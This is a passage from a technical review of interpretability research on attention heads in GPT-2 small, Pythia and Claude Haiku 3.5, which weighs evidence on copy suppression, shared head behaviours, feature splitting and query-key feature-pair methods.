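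To compare the dictionary and circuit accounts of head 10.7 directly, one could group the head's features by job and measure how much each group changes the model's predictions on OpenWebText. The accounts would conflict if features unrelated to suppression caused most of the change, but not if there were many such features with little combined effect.

### Jobs that several heads share

Counting jobs one head at a time also assumes that each job belongs to one head. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan questioned this assumption in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, a collection of informal research notes. They proposed that heads can hold behaviours in superposition, so that several heads perform one behaviour together while each also contributes to others.

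The example of "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" from Elhage and colleagues shows why this might be useful. One head can't complete both phrases without errors, but two heads can take one phrase each. If the model also has to learn "keep … under wraps", it can still manage with two heads by combining them. In this made-up example, head A adds 2 to the logit of "mind", −2 to "bay" and 1 to "wraps" whenever it attends to "keep", and head B adds −2, 2 and 1:

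| Current word | Heads that attend to "keep" | "mind" | "bay" | "wraps" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| in | A | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| at | B | −2 | +2 | +1 |
| under | A and B | 0 | 0 | +2 |

The correct word always gets the largest increase, but completing "under wraps" requires both heads. Someone who studied head A alone would see it attend to "keep" from "under" and mainly promote "mind". This is why Jermyn and his co-authors advise caution about studying a head in isolation.

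Researchers trained small one-layer models on sequences in which certain patterns appeared more often than chance. When there were more incompatible patterns than heads, the models spread each pattern over at least two heads. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a later experiment in which a model had to compress five behaviours into two heads. The result again resembled superposition, but the researchers usually saw this only when the OV circuits were sparse. The model received ready-made attention patterns and learned only how to mix them, whereas a real head has to compute its attention from queries and keys.

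The interpretation of the first experiment is also uncertain. *An OV Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* includes the objection that a one-layer model isn't really a collection of three-token patterns. A behaviour may look scattered over the heads only because the researchers divided the computation in the wrong way. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) reports that the researchers who proposed superposition of heads later decided that their example didn't quite show it.

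Evidence from a trained language model is more useful here. He and colleagues replaced each attention layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 small heads that each write in a single direction, of which 64 are active on a token. They then counted how many original heads it took to account for more than 90% of each small head's output:

| Original heads needed | Share of small heads |
|---|---|
| One | About half |
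| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

These figures come from an appendix. The main text gives about 25% as the share of small heads that draw on several original heads, which matches only those that need three or more. One small head that performs induction for "you" drew almost equally on two original heads, 5.0 and 5.7, both of which do induction. Another performs copy suppression. The shares make it unlikely that attention behaviours involving several heads occur only in toy models. They don't show that half of all attention behaviours in GPT-2 small involve several heads, because they depend on how the replacement divides the layer's work.

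The census would mostly miss a job shared between heads. A feature with equal weight in two heads can score at most 50% for either, so it ranks below any feature that one head writes mostly alone. A head with one job of its own and several shared jobs could therefore look monosemantic.

Dictionaries trained on one layer also can't represent a job that heads in different layers share. For example, heads 10.7 and 11.10 both suppress copied names, but the layer 10 and layer 11 dictionaries would each need their own features for suppression, even if the two heads perform parts of the same job.

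When a model has few heads, one head may help with one task and interfere with another. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) describes a model with three heads trained on two regression tasks, in which one head contributed negatively to the first task and positively to the second. This setting is far from language modelling, but the result is a reason not to assume that a head described as "negative" on name completion is negative on every task.

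A head can also have more features to distinguish than it has dimensions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) includes a toy head with five dimensions and 20 features. Most of the independent directions in its weights still corresponded to one feature each, and the remaining features mainly shared the weakest direction. If real heads behave this way, their strongest jobs could be easy to separate while their minor ones remain mixed together.

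### Features that change with the size of the dictionary

A count based on features also depends on how many features researchers give the dictionary. A dictionary with too few will miss some of what the layer writes, while one with too many may divide a meaningful feature into several narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting.

In their 2023 notes, researchers at Anthropic suggested a way to find the right number of features for a dictionary. They added up the information needed to describe the dictionary and its activations, and compared this with the reconstruction error. On artificial data with a known number of features, dictionaries of the correct size gave the best trade-off. Real networks may not have a best size. Anthropic researchers looked for a size beyond which extra features stopped helping much in networks that recognise handwritten digits, but didn't find one.

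In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained eight dictionaries on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, each with between 768 and 98,304 features. To compare two dictionaries, they inserted a feature from the larger one into the smaller one. A feature that improved the reconstruction supplied information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while one that made it worse mostly duplicated something already there.

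When the dictionary doubled from 768 to 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger dictionary had no close match in the smaller one, including one that responded to "make sure". Many others were finer versions of features in the smaller one, and some seemed to combine several of them.

Leask and colleagues explain such combinations with coloured shapes. A small dictionary can describe three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can have nine features, one for each combination of colour and shape, so that only one is active at a time. Training rewards sparse activations, so it can favour the nine features even though the six simpler ones contain the same information.

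To test whether features are combinations of simpler ones, researchers trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. It divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, German, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. On average, it used about four parts per feature. This is good evidence that many features have simpler parts, although the parts explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

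The same method might split head 6.9's induction feature for "F" into one part for induction and another for the letter. If most of the head's features shared a part, that would support the claim that they belong to one job, without relying on someone's reading of the texts. The absence of a shared part would be harder to interpret, because a head that simply copies could write "F" and "M" in unrelated directions while following the same rule for both.

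Feature splitting could bias the census towards finding either one job or several. A larger dictionary might divide one frequent behaviour into many narrow features, which would fill a head's top ten and hide its other jobs. It might also divide a broad context feature into separate topics, which could make a head like 5.10 look polysemantic.

This problem could affect the census because its dictionaries differ in size. Krzyzanowski judged head 5.10 with one of the two larger dictionaries, and the head's contexts might have looked more alike in a smaller one. Leask and colleagues studied the residual stream rather than attention outputs, so the size of the effect here is unknown. Repeating the census on layer 5 with several dictionary sizes would measure it. That layer contains head 5.10 and heads 5.1 and 5.5, whose behaviour researchers have already tested without a dictionary.

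## Whether features of the output can explain where a head attends

The labels "induction" and "copy suppression" both partly describe where a head attends. As with the "paper" feature, a feature of the attention output can indicate which position a head attended to, but not why it attended there.

Kissane and colleagues list as a limitation of their work that features of the output don't explain where a head attends. They built a tool that traces a feature back through the features of earlier attention layers, but it holds the attention weights fixed at every step. To explain the weights, researchers have to examine what goes into the query and the key.

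### The unexplained part of head 10.7's attention

The circuit account is also incomplete here. McDougall and colleagues acknowledge that they don't explain precisely when head 10.7 suppresses copying, or how strongly in different contexts.

In their weight table, 95.72% of predicted tokens matched their own key best. This ranking shows that the predicted token's direction favours the right key, but not how much of the head's attention score comes from that direction.

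The distinction can matter a lot. Take the query at "and" in "All's fair in love and", and split it into a part along the unembedding vector of "love" and a remainder. The score for the earlier "love" is the sum of what the two parts contribute. Suppose that they contribute 1.5 and 2.5, and that 20 other tokens each score 0:

| Part of the query | Score for "love" | Attention on "love" |
|---|---|---|
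| Both parts | 4.0 | 73% |
| Only the part along "love" | 1.5 | 18% |

In this made-up example, "love" is the best match in both rows, so the weight table would look the same. But the predicted-token direction alone would produce only a quarter of the attention.

The ablation that gave the 76.9% figure doesn't test whether the model's predictions explain where the head attends. Its QK part uses those predictions to choose which contributions to keep, but each retained contribution has the head's original attention weight. The result would be the same even if the rest of the query mostly determined those weights.

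McDougall and colleagues also tried a stricter version, in which they projected the query onto unembedding vectors. This recovered less of the head's effect. They think the likely reason is that the unembedding direction in the residual stream has little influence, which they also found when studying self-repair.

This can be consistent with their test on the name-completion task, in which head 10.7 lost most of its preference for "Mary" once they replaced the name movers' contribution to its input. The replacement removed everything the name movers write, which includes more than the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", so head 10.7 may respond partly to something else that accompanies a prediction of "Mary". The evidence therefore supports the copy-suppression label better as a description of when the head attends to a token than as an account of what information it uses.

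### Attention scores as pairs of features

Features can help with this problem if researchers apply them to the head's input. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, train sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and use them to divide up attention scores. At each position, the stream is a sum of features, a constant and an error:

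x(i) = Σₘ fₘ(i) dₘ + b + ε(i)

Before the softmax, and leaving out scaling and normalisation, a head's score from position i to position j is x(i)ᵀ W_QK x(j). Multiplying out the two sums gives

score = Σₘ Σₙ fₘ(i) fₙ(j) [dₘᵀ W_QK dₙ] + terms containing b or ε

Each term in the double sum pairs one feature in the query with one in the key. The part in square brackets depends only on the weights, so it works like an entry in a lookup table. The activations determine which entries apply to a given text.

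The name-completion task shows what such a table could add to a label. Suppose that S-inhibition heads such as head 8.6 pass the "and" features of Kissane and colleagues to the queries of name movers such as head 9.9, and that the pairs change a name mover's score by these made-up amounts:

| Feature in the query | Key: name before "and" | Key: name after "and" |
|---|---|---|
| The repeated name came before "and" | −1 | +2 |
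| The repeated name came after "and" | +2 | −1 |

The first row applies to "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to". It lowers the score for "John" by 1 and raises the score for "Mary" by 2. "S-inhibition" describes only the first effect, although the second is larger in this example. After the softmax, the difference of 3 would give "Mary" about 20 times as much attention as the first "John" if their scores were otherwise equal. Whether the model raises one score or lowers the other affects only how much attention the two names get relative to the rest of the sentence.

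Kamath and colleagues credit earlier work with computing feature interactions of this kind for important heads in the name-completion task. They also mention an analysis of how attention-output features interact with the keys of later heads. So output features can help explain attention, but only in later heads.

*Sparse Attention Decomposition* (2024) also studies this task and identifies features that carry information between GPT-2's attention heads. It traces parts of the circuit and finds details of its redundant paths that earlier studies missed.

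### Dictionaries trained on queries and keys

A more direct approach is to train one dictionary on a head's queries and another on its keys. Farrell tried this on GPT-2 small and a two-layer attention-only model in a two-week project, reported in *Experiments with Sparse Autoencoders on Attention Heads*.

In the smaller model's induction head, typical query features indicated that the current token was X, and typical key features indicated that the previous token was X, where X was a common token or one of a group of related tokens. The two-head mechanism predicts this pattern.

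Farrell tested one key feature on the text "Mr and Mrs Dursley were perfectly normal. Mr D". The model splits "Dursley" into "D", "urs" and "ley", so induction should predict "urs" after the final "D":

| Activations used for the attention pattern | Probability of "urs" |
|---|---|
| Original queries and keys | 0.89 |
| Reconstructed from all features | 0.88 |
| Without the feature for "I follow D" | 0.008 |
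| With only that key feature | 0.78 |

About 90 key features were active at a time on average, but one of them accounted for most of the prediction. Subtracting it also harmed induction on a repeated random sequence, mainly where the current token was "D". This specificity is good evidence that the feature does what its label suggests. The feature worked less well on its own in the random sequence, where Farrell had to multiply its activation by five to recover a high probability.

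The results for GPT-2 small are weaker. For head 5.1, the features looked similar, but the reconstructed attention on "urs" was only 0.13, compared with 0.63 in the original head. The query dictionary still recovered 97.6% of the loss, so high loss recovery evidently doesn't guarantee an accurate attention pattern, perhaps because other induction heads can make the same prediction.

The original value of 0.63 is high for head 5.1, which usually gives much less attention to single-token matches. Only "D" matches exactly here, since the preceding tokens are "Mrs" and "Mr". These may count as a partial match for the head. One example can't establish this, but measuring only exact prefix length would miss such a tendency.

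In an exploratory comparison of induction heads 5.1 and 5.7 in GPT-2 small, Farrell found no clear difference. This doesn't count against the distinction between heads 5.1 and 5.5, because the comparison didn't include head 5.5. Training was also difficult, and often about 85% of the features for a GPT-2 head were dead.

For the name mover 9.9, the strongest pair combined a key feature for first names with a query feature for contexts in which names have appeared. This explains why the head attends to names, but not why it prefers "Mary", because the same pair was also strongest for both occurrences of "John". The features for the previous-token head 4.11 depended on position, and they reproduced that head's attention well even though each covered a range of about 10 to 20 positions. Farrell didn't study head 10.7.

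### Induction with several matches at once

Kamath and colleagues applied their method to Claude Haiku 3.5, a much larger model. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model predicts "Sally". A small set of heads carries the name from the first "Sally" to the second "Aunt". Their attention scores combine a search for any name with a search for the name of an aunt or uncle.

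The information that Sally is an aunt comes from an earlier step, as in the two-head mechanism. At "Sally", other heads attend to the preceding "Aunt" and copy information from it. Their attention scores come mostly from a query feature for first names and a key feature for titles that precede names. Kamath and colleagues left the role of position for later work, so this result doesn't show that the heads find "Aunt" by its meaning alone.

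The researchers tested the second search by changing the feature for names of aunts and uncles at "Sally", but only where the chosen heads used it to compute attention, leaving the values that the heads copied unchanged. Removing the feature made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict common names for aunts instead. This is good causal evidence that the feature guides attention.

They had to intervene on roughly 3% to 10% of the model's heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they also froze the attention of all the other heads. They suggest that when one head stops attending to "Sally", a later head starts to do so. Attention can thus show a form of self-repair, so changing a single head might badly understate how much a feature matters.

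A variant of the text has "Aunt Mary Sue" in the first sentence and ends with "Aunt Mary". A query feature for "Mary" interacts with a key feature for tokens that follow "Mary", which is ordinary induction. Query and key features for the names of aunts and uncles also interact. Mixed pairs of these features contribute little, so the attention score is roughly a sum of independent matches. This resembles the circuit that D'Angelo and colleagues propose, where each additional matching token adds to the score, except that one of the matches here is between categories rather than specific tokens.

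Similar attributions explain where the rhyming head in *HeadVis* attends. The query feature responds to an "-ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature responds to a line break after an "ee" sound. Luger and colleagues therefore describe inexact induction as induction on features instead of tokens. They found other heads that match words across languages, opposites, or the first items of two lists. Literal copying was more common in early layers.

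Output features would give an incomplete label for the rhyming head. If an output feature promotes a line break and DFA attributes it to an earlier line break, the head would appear to be simply copying. Someone might notice the rhyme by reading examples, but they couldn't infer it from the feature's direction or source position.

### What feature pairs can miss

A list of feature pairs explains the score at one position, but attention depends on the scores at all positions. A head may attend to "Sally" because that token scores highly or because every other token scores poorly. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the other scores, but they have no automatic way to find the important ones.

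Luger and colleagues found another limitation in an early-layer head of Claude Haiku 3.5. The head attends in three unrelated situations:

- From the last three digits of a year to the initial "1", as in "1" and "776".
- Between the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability".
- From one line break to the previous one, which helps the model keep track of line width.

To check that these were different behaviours of the head, the researchers projected its queries, keys and outputs onto the directions in which they vary most. The three groups separated in all three. This is stronger evidence that the head has several functions than unrelated output features alone would be, because the groups also separate in the queries and keys, which determine where the head attends. Luger and colleagues still treat such projections as a source of hypotheses, since the directions with the most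 variation aren't necessarily those that affect attention.

For individual years, feature pairs gave a sensible explanation of the head's attention, with one feature representing the "1" and the other the three digits after it. But when the researchers varied the year in a fixed sentence, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. The attributions had given no sign of this cutoff. So an explanation that is correct for individual examples may not predict the head's attention on new ones.

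Analysis with the same tools suggested that another head has a single function. This head had seemed to specialise in choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but on ordinary text it also selected relevant content in dialogues and other settings. Different features were active in each case, but several key features that were almost at right angles in the residual stream became similar after multiplication by the head's key weights, so the head responded to them in a similar way.

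This suggests a way to decide borderline cases in GPT-2 small, such as head 5.10, whose output features respond to many different contexts. A single rule is more plausible if features for those contexts become similar in the head's queries and keys, while several associations are more likely if the features stay separate. Luger and colleagues are only tentatively confident that the answer-selection head has a single function, because they examined few examples and don't have a precise description to test.

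### Learning features that include attention

In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic also report preliminary attempts to learn units that include both where information comes from and what information is moved. They trained dictionaries on attention outputs too and found induction features in them, but concluded that these features do not help explain how attention patterns form.

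Their main alternative, the multi-token transcoder, uses an encoder to detect a feature at the source position, a learned mixture of the model's existing attention patterns to move it, and a decoder to write the result at the destination. In an 18-layer model, induction features relied mainly on known induction heads, and several often used almost the same mixture. The method therefore identifies what is read at the source and what is written at the destination, but it uses the model's attention patterns without explaining them.

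When the researchers restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoders usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and the features looked worse. This supports the idea that heads share some behaviours, but it doesn't establish which ones.

A second experiment, "QK diagonalization", was designed to explain the attention patterns. It learns matched pairs of query and key features for a head and lets each query feature interact only with its paired key feature. The sum of these interactions should reproduce the head's attention. Jermyn and colleagues could not reconstruct the attention accurately with few active pairs, and in almost every version about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. Some of these features matched on surnames, on syllables that start with C or K, or on words for directions.

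The researchers found this result puzzling and suspected that pairs of single directions were too simple to represent attention. If so, induction may dominate the results more because of the method than because of the model. A method that recovers little besides induction would also be a poor test of copy suppression.

Low-rank sparse attention, the method He and colleagues used to produce the small heads in Pythia-160M, learns its own attention patterns. Each small head writes a single direction, but its QK circuit has 64 dimensions, as in the original heads. Each layer has 96 of these circuits, and 64 small heads share each one.

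Each small head has a narrow output, so researchers can connect that output to the features that drive the head's attention. The small head that performs induction for "you" uses query features for the current token. Its key features indicate that the attended token is "you" and that a particular token, such as "thank" or "with", came before it. Both the query and key features match the two-head induction mechanism, although the label covers only one copied word.

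When He and colleagues kept the original query and key weights fixed, the replacement left 12.4% of the variance unexplained, compared with 11.3% when it learned its own weights from a random start. The replacement's attention is not simply a copy of the original, so an explanation of a small head's attention doesn't automatically apply to the original heads.

Reducing the QK circuits below 64 dimensions made the results considerably worse. He et al. suggest that induction may inherently need many dimensions, because the head has to recognise many possible previous tokens. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov et al., 2026) uses small groups of dimensions rather than single directions. Attention is high when query and key features align within one of these groups.

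Luger and colleagues raise the related objection that multi-token transcoders and low-rank sparse attention, like attention-output dictionaries, give each unit a single output direction and so split one copying rule into many units.

### What these methods add on copy suppression

Most of the evidence from these methods concerns induction in models other than GPT-2 small:

| Work | Models | Copy suppression |
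|---|---|---|
| Farrell | Two-layer attention-only model and GPT-2 small | Not covered |
| Jermyn and colleagues | 18-layer model | Not covered |
| Kamath and colleagues | Claude Haiku 3.5 | Not covered |
| Luger and colleagues | Mainly Claude Haiku 3.5 | Not covered |
| He and colleagues | Pythia-160M and Llama-3.1-8B | One small head in Pythia-160M |

He et al. describe their small head, in layer 8, as attending to a previous subject and suppressing its copy. This supports the claim that copy suppression is recognisable outside GPT-2 small. But they present the head briefly, as an example of a known behaviour, and don't say whether a prediction of the subject causes the head to attend to it. Their description therefore doesn't fill the gap in the account of head 10.7.

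Luger and colleagues also describe "same-set suppression", in which a head suppresses attention to items that belong together. In sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, although one was foreign, a head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city 98% of the time. Copy suppression instead lowers the logit of a copied token, and head 10.7 attends in almost the opposite way, to the token that matches the prediction.

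Researchers could apply feature pairs directly to head 10.7, using the dictionaries Joseph Bloom released in 2024 for the residual stream at every layer of GPT-2 small. For text in which the head suppresses a copy, they could divide the query features into those that raise the copied token's logit and those that don't. They could then remove each group only from this head's query and measure how much the head attends to the token's earlier occurrence.

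If removing the first group caused most of the drop in attention, the head would be using the prediction itself. If removing the second group caused most of the drop, the features in that group could identify what else attracts the head's attention. The experiment should also remove the error term separately, since the missing information might not be in the dictionary at all.
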